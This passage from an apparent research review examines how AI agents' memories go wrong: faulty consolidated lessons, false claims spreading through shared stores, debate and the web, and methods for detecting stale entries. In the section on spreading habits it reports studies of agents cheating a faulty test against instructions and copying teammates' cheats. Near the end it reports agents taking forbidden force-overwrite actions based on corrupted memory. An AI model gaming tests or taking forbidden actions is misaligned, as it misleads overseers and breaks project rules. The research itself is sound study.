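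Raw records also did well on ordinary agent tasks, where the researchers shortened each run but never merged runs. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 91% of tasks with these records, compared with 57% to 75% with three methods that distil lessons. The results were closer on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from one method, ACE, and at most 70% with records. All of these tests put the whole memory in the prompt, which an agent with years of logs could not do.

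### Where the damage comes from

Zhang and colleagues trace the faulty lessons to three causes. The first is wrong grouping, when a model draws one lesson from tasks that have little in common. On the puzzles, a model that was free to keep raw examples eventually collected some from all six families, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to consolidate every eight examples, it often merged different families. An agent running battery experiments could similarly derive one rule for storing cells from tests on two chemistries that age differently.

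The second cause of errors is losing the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up and placing an object misled the agent when it also had to clean the object first. To measure the effect over a longer period, the researchers gave an agent 15 science tasks in sequence. One version of its memory covered only the current task, and the other combined lessons from all tasks so far. The agent scored 203 points lower in total with the combined memory. A language model labelled about five times as many entries overgeneral in the combined memory as in the single-task memory, and about twenty times as many useless.

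A single bad lesson in memory can lower an agent's success rate. One shopping agent had a stored procedure that led it to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought the product. Deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

The third cause is overfitting, which occurs when the examples are too similar. After repeated consolidation of puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. If all of the battery agent's early experiments used cells from one supplier, its lessons might describe that supplier's cells and contain little about the additive.

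Another experiment varied what the model could see and change at each update. All versions received the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Read and rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Read old lessons, only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Read old lessons, add and delete | 64.0% |
| Only add new lessons, without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
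| Keep raw solutions, no lessons | 76.6% |

Even the best way of writing lessons scored below the raw solutions, which suggests that the first summary already loses some information. The table only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step, since forbidding rewrites raised the score by 6.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20 points, apparently because the model wrote worse lessons when it could see its earlier ones.

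Hiding existing lessons from the model is impractical over long runs because it then stores many duplicates, and it didn't help with batches of eight puzzles. Letting the model delete lessons but not edit them looks more usable. Waiting for more evidence before consolidating also helps. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, with rewriting allowed, accuracy was 59.0% after 400 steps.

It is less clear that agents should decide for themselves when to consolidate. The abstract reports that agents with this choice scored twice as high as those forced to consolidate. In the ten-run comparison, the agents with a choice were 6 points ahead after 400 steps with single puzzles, but 8 points behind with batches of 8 and 4 points behind with batches of 32.

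### How a deleted rule can return

The solutions in ARC-AGI Stream were correct whatever the memory contained. An agent that learns from its own work has no such protection, because its rules influence the runs from which it will draw the next rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop that they call error reproduction:

faulty rule → actions → record of those actions → new faulty rule

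Suppose the battery agent adopts the false rule that this laboratory's data need no temperature check. It skips the check in six projects, and nothing visibly goes wrong. A developer then deletes the rule. At the next consolidation, the agent reads the logs of those six projects, which all appear successful, and again concludes that the check is unnecessary. Unlike the copying measured by the copy function, this kind of error can recur when the false rule is no longer in the store.

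Wang and colleagues divide the chance of this happening in one round of rule-writing into three parts. Let q be the probability that the agent draws on at least one record made under a faulty rule, α the probability that the new rule is then faulty, and η the probability that the store accepts it. The chance that a faulty rule enters the store by this route is

q × α × η

If the three values were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the chance would be 16% per round. Deleting the original rule does not change the old records or remove the rules already derived from them. A developer can lower q by excluding the affected records, or η by checking new rules before storing them.

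The evidence for the loop is still indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as faulty if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than other tasks. In most of six settings, rules with flagged ancestors were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 points. But some families of rules may have been flagged because the agent retrieved them for harder tasks. The paper also doesn't report the group sizes needed to judge the gaps, and nobody has yet shown that a particular error returned through this loop.

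### Using a rule once

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps records of past runs and their outcomes but discards every rule after one use. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly, extracts action patterns from successes, writes a general strategy, or writes warnings based on failures. When the task ends, the agent stores the new run but not the guidance.

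To choose among the four, the system looks at up to ten similar past tasks. A success counts as 1, minus 0.05 if writing guidance took an extra call to the model. If N is the number of similar tasks and n the number that used a given method, the method's score is usually

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

The second term favours methods the agent has rarely tried. In the paper's invented example, the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Past failures on similar tasks lead the system to choose warnings, such as one against heating an object before picking it up.

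Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, it averaged 59.9% success on new tasks, compared with 53.5% for storing only records, 49.0% for storing only rules and 49.3% for storing both. It also needed the fewest model calls on average of the four designs.

It had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Google's Gemma 4. On ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method that stores written reflections, scored 98.0% against 97.3%, and on ScienceWorld, storing both records and rules scored 56.3% against 54.1%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

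Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in more than how it treats rules, so the researchers also compared it with a version that kept its guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

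Discarding rules helped Llama, the weaker model, the most, so stronger models may gain less from it. Having GPT-5.5 screen new rules before they were stored had mixed results on WebShop. Screening raised the success rate of the rules-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Discarding correct rules can hurt performance. In a small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, correct rules raised success from 23% to 40%, while wrong ones lowered it to 20%. Errors can also still reproduce under this design, because the agent keeps records of runs that bad guidance may have shaped. The design also relies on a success or failure signal after each task, which the battery agent lacks for R.

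## How false claims spread between agents and through shared sources

So far, a single research agent has written and read the notes on D. Now suppose six agents working on battery projects share one store, and one of them writes the false verdict Q after its incomplete check. The other five never saw the script crash. When they find "D passed quality control" under a colleague's name, they have no particular reason to repeat the check, since a shared store is meant to save them that work.

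### When one false entry becomes several

How far Q spreads depends on how many agents read it, how likely a reader is to adopt it, and how likely an agent that has adopted it is to write it back in a new entry. The average number of new false entries per false entry is

R = readers × chance of adoption × chance of writing it back

If each of five readers has a 50% chance of adopting a false claim and a 20% chance of then writing it back, R = 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. One false entry leads on average to half an entry in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on, so the total, including the original, approaches 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the agents adopt the claim 80% of the time and write it back half of the time, R = 2, and the fifth round alone adds an average of 32 false entries. R also grows with the size of the team, even if the agents' rates stay the same. With 15 readers at the lower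 rates, R would be 1.5.

The model leaves out several factors. A team has a limited number of agents, which soon encounter copies of a claim they already hold, so growth slows. The chance that an agent adopts a false claim changes when a true entry appears beside it or when several copies appear to agree. Agents may also correct or delete entries. Not every agent reads every other agent's work, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that the pattern of connections determines the routes an unsupported claim can take. Finally, R counts copies rather than harm, so an entry that nobody writes back has R = 0 but can still mislead everyone who reads it.

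### Six agents and one store

This last point mattered in an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents worked for six rounds on a shared store, using invented facts that no model could already know. A separate model then answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

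When the store held one false entry and no true one to contradict it, the answering model repeated the false value in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. It had no other source, so these rates are probably near the top of what a real team would see. With a true entry beside the false one, 15% of answers gave only the false value and another 29% gave both. Claude mentioned the false value in 16% of these tests and Qwen in 60%. The true entry helped less when it was outnumbered. With three or more false entries, 42% of answers gave only the false value.

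To measure the effect of writing back, Li and colleagues reran 60 scenarios with Qwen and Claude but stopped the agents from reading the store. Claude's agents proposed 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, so roughly three quarters of their earlier claims had followed from reading one another's entries. But the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27 with Claude and stayed at 33 with Qwen. R was therefore close to zero for false claims, and nearly all the harm came from agents' original false entries.

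Llama may well behave differently. With free sharing, its agents proposed 7.35 false claims per scenario, compared with 0.56 to 0.81 for the other models. Most of Llama's false claims restated something without citing it. There was no Llama run without access to the store, so it is unclear how many of those claims came from reading the store.

A developer could try to keep false claims out of an agent's memory by setting conditions that a claim must meet before it is stored. Li and colleagues tested several such conditions, including in scenarios where an agent received a false claim from one source and a copy of it from another. The table shows how often the answering model then asserted the false claim.

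| Condition for entering the store | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official register |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| More support than contradiction | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Approval by a language model | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two sources that are not near-duplicates | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| An authoritative type of source | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Two independent sources, with the true copying relations supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

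The last condition uses information that no working system has, and the researchers tested it with only two of the models. Even this condition admitted a false claim 95% of the time when two independent sources made it, because knowing which sources copied others does not show whether a claim is true.

The stricter conditions also rejected many true claims. Across all scenarios, the rule against near-duplicates admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones. Requiring an authoritative type of source worked better, admitting 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. Mem0 removed many repeated entries by merging duplicates, but the store still held a false claim in about as many scenarios as before.

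### Teams that discuss their answers

Agents also pass claims to one another directly, in messages that may never be saved to a memory store. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some members of an honest three-agent team a false passage relevant to a question and let the team debate. They compared this with a majority vote among three separate runs of the same model, with the same number of runs reading the passage. The comparison shows whether discussion itself protects the team or whether the agents that didn't read the passage just outnumber those that did.

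With one misinformed agent, debate never did significantly better than voting. On moral judgements it did 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded other agents who would otherwise have outvoted it. They adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's, but it dissented far more often. They adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

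When most of the team had read the false passage, debate scored up to 24 points higher than the vote. But a team in which every agent had read it still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not.

Becker and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. Fully misinformed teams that voted gained up to 18 points, and teams with true information had no significant loss. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, apparently because the list came too late. All three models were open-weight. The researchers had chosen passages that reliably mislead, so the losses are larger than ordinary mistakes would cause.

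The warning resembles one tested in *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studies ideas and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt. Agents wrote these ideas into files, so the ideas survived when an agent's context was cleared, but they did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested were prone to shared false memories, especially on ambiguous and specialised topics, so a research team has more reason for caution than most.

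### Habits spread as well

Agents can also learn a way of working from a shared record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, many of whom could see their teammates' earlier submissions.

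In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In smaller teams where Vaid controlled what the record contained, agents were far more likely to copy a teammate's cheat if it was marked as accepted. Rejection gave limited protection. A reviewer model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

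These experiments measure rule-breaking, not factual belief. The copied code did pass the faulty test, and an agent could use it while knowing that the test was wrong. The results are still relevant to Q, because the agent that wrote Q also left an example of how to check a dataset. Another agent could copy the habit of checking one file and reporting on all six.

It is less certain how much of such a habit survives in written notes. Vaid also followed agents onto a second problem, for which the record was empty. When the conversation continued, agents cheated on the second problem 70% of the time after an accepted cheat on the first and 32% of the time after an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Models also differ greatly. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in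 all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. If a team withdraws Q but leaves the old entry in view, it should therefore expect some agents to keep following Q's example.

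### The web as a shared store

Agents publish and retrieve text on the web on a large scale, and nobody controls which agents write there the way a company can for its own store. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The detector classed 39% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 43% in June. Most of the questions asked ChatGPT to compare things such as products, so the share may be lower for scientific topics.

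Druck and Smith then simulated retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents it has looked up, when those documents can include the model's own writing. A model answered a question ten times from real web pages. It then expanded an answer into an article, which either replaced one of the pages or joined the pool that the model searched, and the cycle repeated. They called a question "collapsed" when all ten answers named the same items or, for questions that didn't call for a list, when every pair of answers they sampled said essentially the same thing.

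By the end, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (80%) had collapsed. Replacing a single page raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 23%, while replacing every page at once raised it to 29%. The models cited their own articles 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for pages by people. Better quality explains only part of this preference. Among pages with top ratings for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited 38% of their own and 13% of the others.

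These simulations measure a loss of variety. Druck and Smith left out purely factual questions because their answers should agree. In one run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from appearing in every answer to appearing in none, which made the answers narrower but not false. The simulations also added no new human writing, so the real web would probably change more slowly. A research agent faces this danger with open questions. If several mechanisms could explain R, the alternatives to H might disappear from what the agent reads before anyone has tested them.

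Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured accuracy as well. They took 1,000 search questions with known answers, collected ten real web pages for each, and added AI-written pages one at a time until 67% of the pool was AI-written. In one version, a model compiled the new pages from the real ones. In the other, it wrote fluent pages and replaced facts with plausible errors. They ranked the pages with either BM25, a standard word-matching method, or a language model.

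| Pages added | Ranking method | AI-written share of the top ten | Answer accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from real pages | BM25 | 81% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| Compiled from real pages | Language model | 80% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Deliberately falsified | BM25 | 19% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Deliberately falsified | Language model | 0.1% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

The compiled pages came to dominate the search results without making the answers noticeably worse. The pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%). But the system lost independent sources, since ten compiled pages may all draw on the same few originals. If one of those originals is wrong, the pages will seem to confirm one another.

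The falsified pages did little damage, mainly because the answering model almost never cited them. This is reassuring for common questions, but the model may have been able to answer many of those without the pages. It could not determine on its own whether D is sound, so a page by the additive's seller would be harder to dismiss.

A mathematical model by Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, helps explain when repeated reuse removes information. If a word makes up a fraction p of all text and a model generates M words from the same distribution, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is

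(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a batch of 100,000 words. Its frequency stays the same on average, but if new text completely replaces the old, a word that drops out once never returns. Choosing what to publish can counteract this loss. In Riis's model, publication rules that reward correctness or quality can preserve deeper structure, while rules that merely reproduce what is common make the text statistically shallow.

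The model describes strings of words and does not represent whether they are true. Still, corrections are often rare. The laboratory's notice about its temperature chamber might appear on one page while fifty pages repeat results from D, so careless reuse would tend to lose the notice first.

### Retracted papers and borrowed confirmation

The scientific literature is a shared store from which journals can formally withdraw a claim by retracting a paper, but a retraction does not change the papers that have already cited it. Chauhan (2026) notes in *Dead Science Walking* that retracted papers often continue to be cited approvingly, and that scientific correction, from failed replications to retraction, takes months to decades. An agent therefore cannot assume that an old paper is reliable because a recent one cites it.

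Language models have handled retractions badly. Chauhan describes a 2025 study by Thelwall and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or otherwise in doubt, and none of the reports mentioned the problem. In another 2025 study, by Yao and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Newer assistants may do better, particularly if they look up a paper's status, which is easy because public databases list retractions.

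Chauhan proposes scoring research systems on this:

R_a = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers, would score 0.95. The score is easy to compute, but a high one can be misleading. Retractions are rare, so a system that never checks for them might still score around 0.998 on ordinary topics. The formula also weights every citation equally, even though the whole argument may depend on one retracted paper.

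Retraction covers only claims that someone has formally withdrawn. The literature also gives too favourable a picture of what works, because many failed experiments are never published. Chauhan measures this bias as the share of hypotheses the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56, which is rough because the 0.92 is an assumption and a failed replication does not prove the original result false. An agent that relies on this literature can go wrong without inventing anything. If it retrieves only the early papers on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, the theory will seem well supported, and the agent will miss the large replication that found little sign of the effect.

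An agent's own claims can enter this store too. Suppose the battery agent publishes R as a preprint. An agent at another institute then writes in a review that the additive improves capacity by 8%, citing the preprint. Months later, the battery agent finds the review and stores "independent work supports R". It is now treating its own claim as independent confirmation, although nobody has tested another cell. Chauhan calls this replication laundering.

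Tracing the citations would show that the review rests on the preprint and the preprint on D. That requires complete citations, and machine-written ones are sometimes invented. Chauhan cites the company GPTZero, which counted 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The evidence for laundering itself is indirect. Its components exist, but Chauhan acknowledges that the case for the full loop is structural and gives no documented example.

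### How many opinions two checkers are worth

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that AI systems built on the same models and data share the same blind spots, so when one replicates another's work, the replication is not an independent test. If so, having a second such system check each claim before others rely on it may not catch the first system's errors.

The size of this problem depends on how strongly the checkers' mistakes are correlated. Suppose that each checker misses a fraction p of errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same error is

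P(both miss) = p² + ρ p (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2² = 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. The second checker still reduces missed errors from 20% to 12%, but three times as many get through as would if their misses were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such correlations for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

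k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding models with the same average correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

Some of this agreement may reflect ambiguous sentences, which the models read defensibly but differently from the human majority. Ambiguity cannot explain all of it, because the correlation was 0.44 on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses and the benchmark defined the correct choice. The panel's models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, and checking a research result is a different task from comparing sentences.

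Using models from different developers, the obvious reply to Jeannot, helped little in Kohli's tests. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. If developers could build models with an average correlation of 0.20, nine of them would be worth about 3.5 independent votes.

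Jeannot's essay also overstates the contrast with human science by describing errors in human research as largely uncorrelated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth only four to six independent votes. People share assumptions too, although they did better than the models on this measure.

Giving the checkers different evidence may matter more than using different models. Two models that read only "D passed quality control" will both miss the crashed script, however good they are and whoever built them. A single model that reads the script's log could quickly find "file 1 of 6". When a claim is about code or mathematics, a program can do part of the checking by running tests or verifying a proof. How reliable that check is depends on what it tests, as the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments showed.

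Even the complete log would not expose the temperature chamber's misreadings, because the wrong temperatures are already in D. Jeannot argues that the final check in science is contact with nature, which here would mean new measurements. Repeating the test on a few dozen cells in a different chamber could show the team that R does not hold. Having more models read the same table might not reveal this.

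## How an agent can notice that an entry is wrong

Measuring a few dozen cells in another chamber could expose the fault in D, but an agent with thousands of entries can't repeat the work behind each one. It needs signals that take less work to check and suggest which entries may be wrong. An entry may conflict with new evidence, be old, have weak support, or disagree with other entries. The agent can also make a fresh check of the entry against the world. The table shows which kinds of wrong entry each signal can catch.

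| Signal | False when written | Out of date | Too broad | Rests on a failed premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with new evidence | If the evidence concerns the same fact | Yes, but the conflict may only be implied | If a counterexample turns up | If the agent connects the evidence to the premise |
| Age | No | Partly | No | No |
| Weak support | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Disagreement among entries | If another entry has a separate origin | If the store holds both versions | Sometimes | Rarely |
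| Fresh check | Yes | Yes | If it covers new conditions | If it tests the premise itself |

By testing whether an entry's evidence supports it, an agent can catch the false verdict Q and a rule about all lithium batteries that cites only one type of cell. The agent can't detect the chamber's misreading this way, because a complete check would have given Q proper support even though Q is false.

### Conflicts that nobody states

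In STALE, Chao and colleagues tested two kinds of implied conflict. In some scenarios, the new observation concerns the same attribute as the old entry, as in the example of the move from Seattle to Portland. In others, it changes something the old entry depends on. For instance, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes even though nobody has mentioned cycling again.

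The researchers hid both observations in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and asked three questions about each scenario. The first was whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", which assumes the old state still holds. The third was a request for a commuting plan, with no mention of cycling or the injury.

Among the models tested on their own, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% of its answers correct overall, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. CUPMem, a prototype memory system by the same researchers, raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by type of conflict.

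| Question | Gemini: same attribute | Gemini: dependent attribute | CUPMem: same attribute | CUPMem: dependent attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old state | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Takes the old state for granted | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Makes an ordinary request | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini usually recognised that an entry was outdated when asked about it, but accepted the premise of most questions that assumed it still held. This is worrying for a research agent because its tasks contain many such assumptions. For example, an instruction to plan experiments on the lithium film assumes H, which in turn assumes R.

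Finding the new evidence was not the main difficulty. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, another memory system, retrieved the new observation for 78% of the questions that took the old state for granted, but still got 99% of those wrong. When the new observation first arrived, LightMem's search often found the old entry, but the system judged only 3.3% of those old entries to need an update.

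CUPMem makes that comparison more thorough. When new evidence arrives, it searches for entries the evidence could affect, including those about other parts of the user's life. A model then decides whether to keep each entry, replace it, mark it as stale or mark its current value as unknown. This helped most when a question contained a false assumption. CUPMem did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so marking an entry as stale doesn't ensure that the agent plans around the change.

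Some of STALE's conflicts are debatable. One scenario treats "the user lives in Portland" as invalid after the user finds a desert scorpion in a boot, but the user might be travelling, so a sensible assistant would ask.

Later scores are higher, but they come from a different test. *TRACE* adapted STALE's dependent conflicts to an agent that rejoins a team after its teammates have changed the shared state. Its method looks for events during the agent's absence that could have made its old entries wrong, then has a model check each suspected link between an event and an entry. With Gemini 3 Flash, this method scored 88.8% and a simple baseline scored 70.3%. The adapted test is probably easier than the original, since even the baseline scored above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on the original's dependent conflicts.

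On a smaller set with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% to *TRACE*'s 58.9%, but used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as *TRACE*. *TRACE* gave no consistent benefit when the new information explicitly replaced the old.

Comparing every new statement with the existing store also takes time. In *StaleBench* (2026), one system that works much like Mem0 took 3.1 hours to process 329 statements, or about 34 seconds each. An update can also fail without an obvious sign. With a smaller model, some updates changed an entry's label but left the old text in place.

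### When the newest statement is false

STALE rewards a system for preferring the later observation, but later statements can also be false. After the laboratory's notice, the additive's seller could publish a page repeating the claim that D is sound. An agent that always trusts the newest statement would then restore the error.

In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on the histories of 12 simulated users, each with about 52 sessions. Every history contained three kinds of conflict: true updates that should replace an old fact, later remarks that falsely contradicted an unchanged fact, and preferences that held under different conditions.

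The six systems' average accuracy was 36% after true updates, 29% after false contradictions and 59% for the conditional preferences. When asked whether the history contained a contradiction, no system recognised it more than 25% of the time. Memobase correctly answered 42% of the questions with false contradictions but recognised only 7% of the contradictions, so a correct answer doesn't show that a system noticed the contradiction.

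Scores on conditional preferences ranged from 16% for LangMem to 84% for MemOS. An entry that loses its condition becomes too broad, and the system can't recognise the mistake from the entry alone. *EvalMem* (2026), another benchmark for memory systems, reports its lowest accuracy, 47.3%, on a subset about rollbacks, which are changes that are later undone.

An entry's date can mislead even a model that reads it correctly. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen models a current fact and a stale note that contradicted it. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ignored the note when nothing made it look current. Dating the note later than the current fact raised the rate at which this model followed it by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 26 for the smallest model. A difference of one day was enough to raise the rate. Giving the note an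 official-sounding source raised it by only 11 to 14 points.

Much larger models may be less easily misled, but the result is a reason to store the date of an observation separately from the date its entry was last rewritten. If the battery agent condenses its notes in session 21, the line "D passed quality control" gets a later date than the laboratory's notice from session 20, even though the check took place weeks earlier.

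A version number can be more informative than age. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) proposes that online services attach version stamps to the advice they return after an error, so that an agent that has stored a fix can discard it when the underlying data change. The battery agent could use one request to compare D's release number with the laboratory's latest. This would detect an outdated release, but it would detect the chamber fault only after the laboratory published a correction.

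Showing the model more entries so it can spot disagreements may not help either. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the newest statement. Going with the majority of entries doesn't work when they are copies of one another, as the failure of the majority-agreement gate showed. According to *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), models are better at describing a conflict than at asking the question that would settle it.

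### Keeping rival conclusions

*Belief Memory* stores several possible conclusions with their probabilities, so the agent can revise its judgment later. After the script's crash, the agent might store both "the script cannot read D's later files" and "the machine was short of memory that afternoon". The second explanation gives it a reason to try the script again.

When a new observation supports a candidate, the system combines the old probability p with the strength of the new evidence Δ by a rule called noisy-OR:

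p_new = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

The rule multiplies the chances that each piece of evidence fails to establish the conclusion, then subtracts the product from 1. With supports of 0.4 and 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the combined support is 0.7. The system caps the result at 0.99.

This multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the agent copies one observation with a support of 0.4 into three entries and counts each as new evidence. The rule gives

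1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

The agent has learned nothing since the first entry, but the probability has nearly doubled. In the published system, new conclusions start with strengths between 0.7 and 0.9, so the probability would rise faster. Three copies at 0.7 would give 0.973. The strengths are also a language model's own estimates, which the paper treats as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

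When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the system cuts the existing conclusion's score to 0.25, however much evidence supported it. This helps the agent abandon a mistake quickly, but a single false remark could also cut a well-tested fact's score to 0.25.

*Belief Memory* showed modest benchmark gains for conversations and larger ones for tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 42.4 out of 100 on LoCoMo for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 41.0 for Mem0. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7. It completed 58.7% of household tasks in ALFWorld, or 59.9% with half of its stored experience. The next best method completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%.

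The system corrected planted errors on ALFWorld nearly twice as often as a version that stored single conclusions. The probabilities' contribution to the overall scores is less clear. Replacing them with single conclusions cut the LoCoMo score to 22.6, far below Mem0's, even though Mem0 also stores single conclusions, so the replacement must have harmed the system in other ways too.

An agent can use a simple safeguard against copied evidence: group observations by origin and count each origin once. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version to rules about how an environment responds to actions. A rule may guide decisions only after enough separate episodes, objects and tests support it. The event that suggested the rule can't validate it by itself, and neither can a success that came from following it.

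EvoBelief also responds to counterexamples by narrowing a rule to the conditions that its remaining evidence supports. This makes it one of the few designs that deal directly with overly broad entries. If the additive failed in a second type of cell, the agent would restrict the rule to the first type instead of discarding it.

On ALFWorld, learned rules raised EvoBelief's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. In a simulated reactor laboratory, EvoBelief completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the hard ones, while the other methods completed none. These comparisons test the whole system, so the requirement for independent support may account for only part of the gain.

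### Checking before acting

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) tests what happens when a coding agent checks its memory against the current state of a project. In one example, a stored record lists a code branch as unprotected, but the project has since protected it. Relying on that record, the agent would overwrite the branch by force, which the project's rules now forbid.

When the agent proposes an action, StateWise removes or changes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, it depends on that record, so StateWise checks the record by inspecting the project without changing anything, or by asking the developer if the record concerns the developer's wishes. It then saves the correction and has the agent make a new plan.

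The main test had 150 cases, of which 125 required an action and 25 required the agent to stop. The researchers changed only one important record in each case.

| State of the record | Correct outcome, all cases | Correct outcome, cases requiring an action | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
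| Corrupted, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

Deleting the corrupted record prevented most of the unsafe actions but recovered little of the lost work. In cases that required an action, the agent still succeeded less than half as often as it did with a correct record. An agent that suspects that Q is wrong should therefore rerun the check and store the result. If it only deletes Q, it no longer knows whether anyone has examined D.

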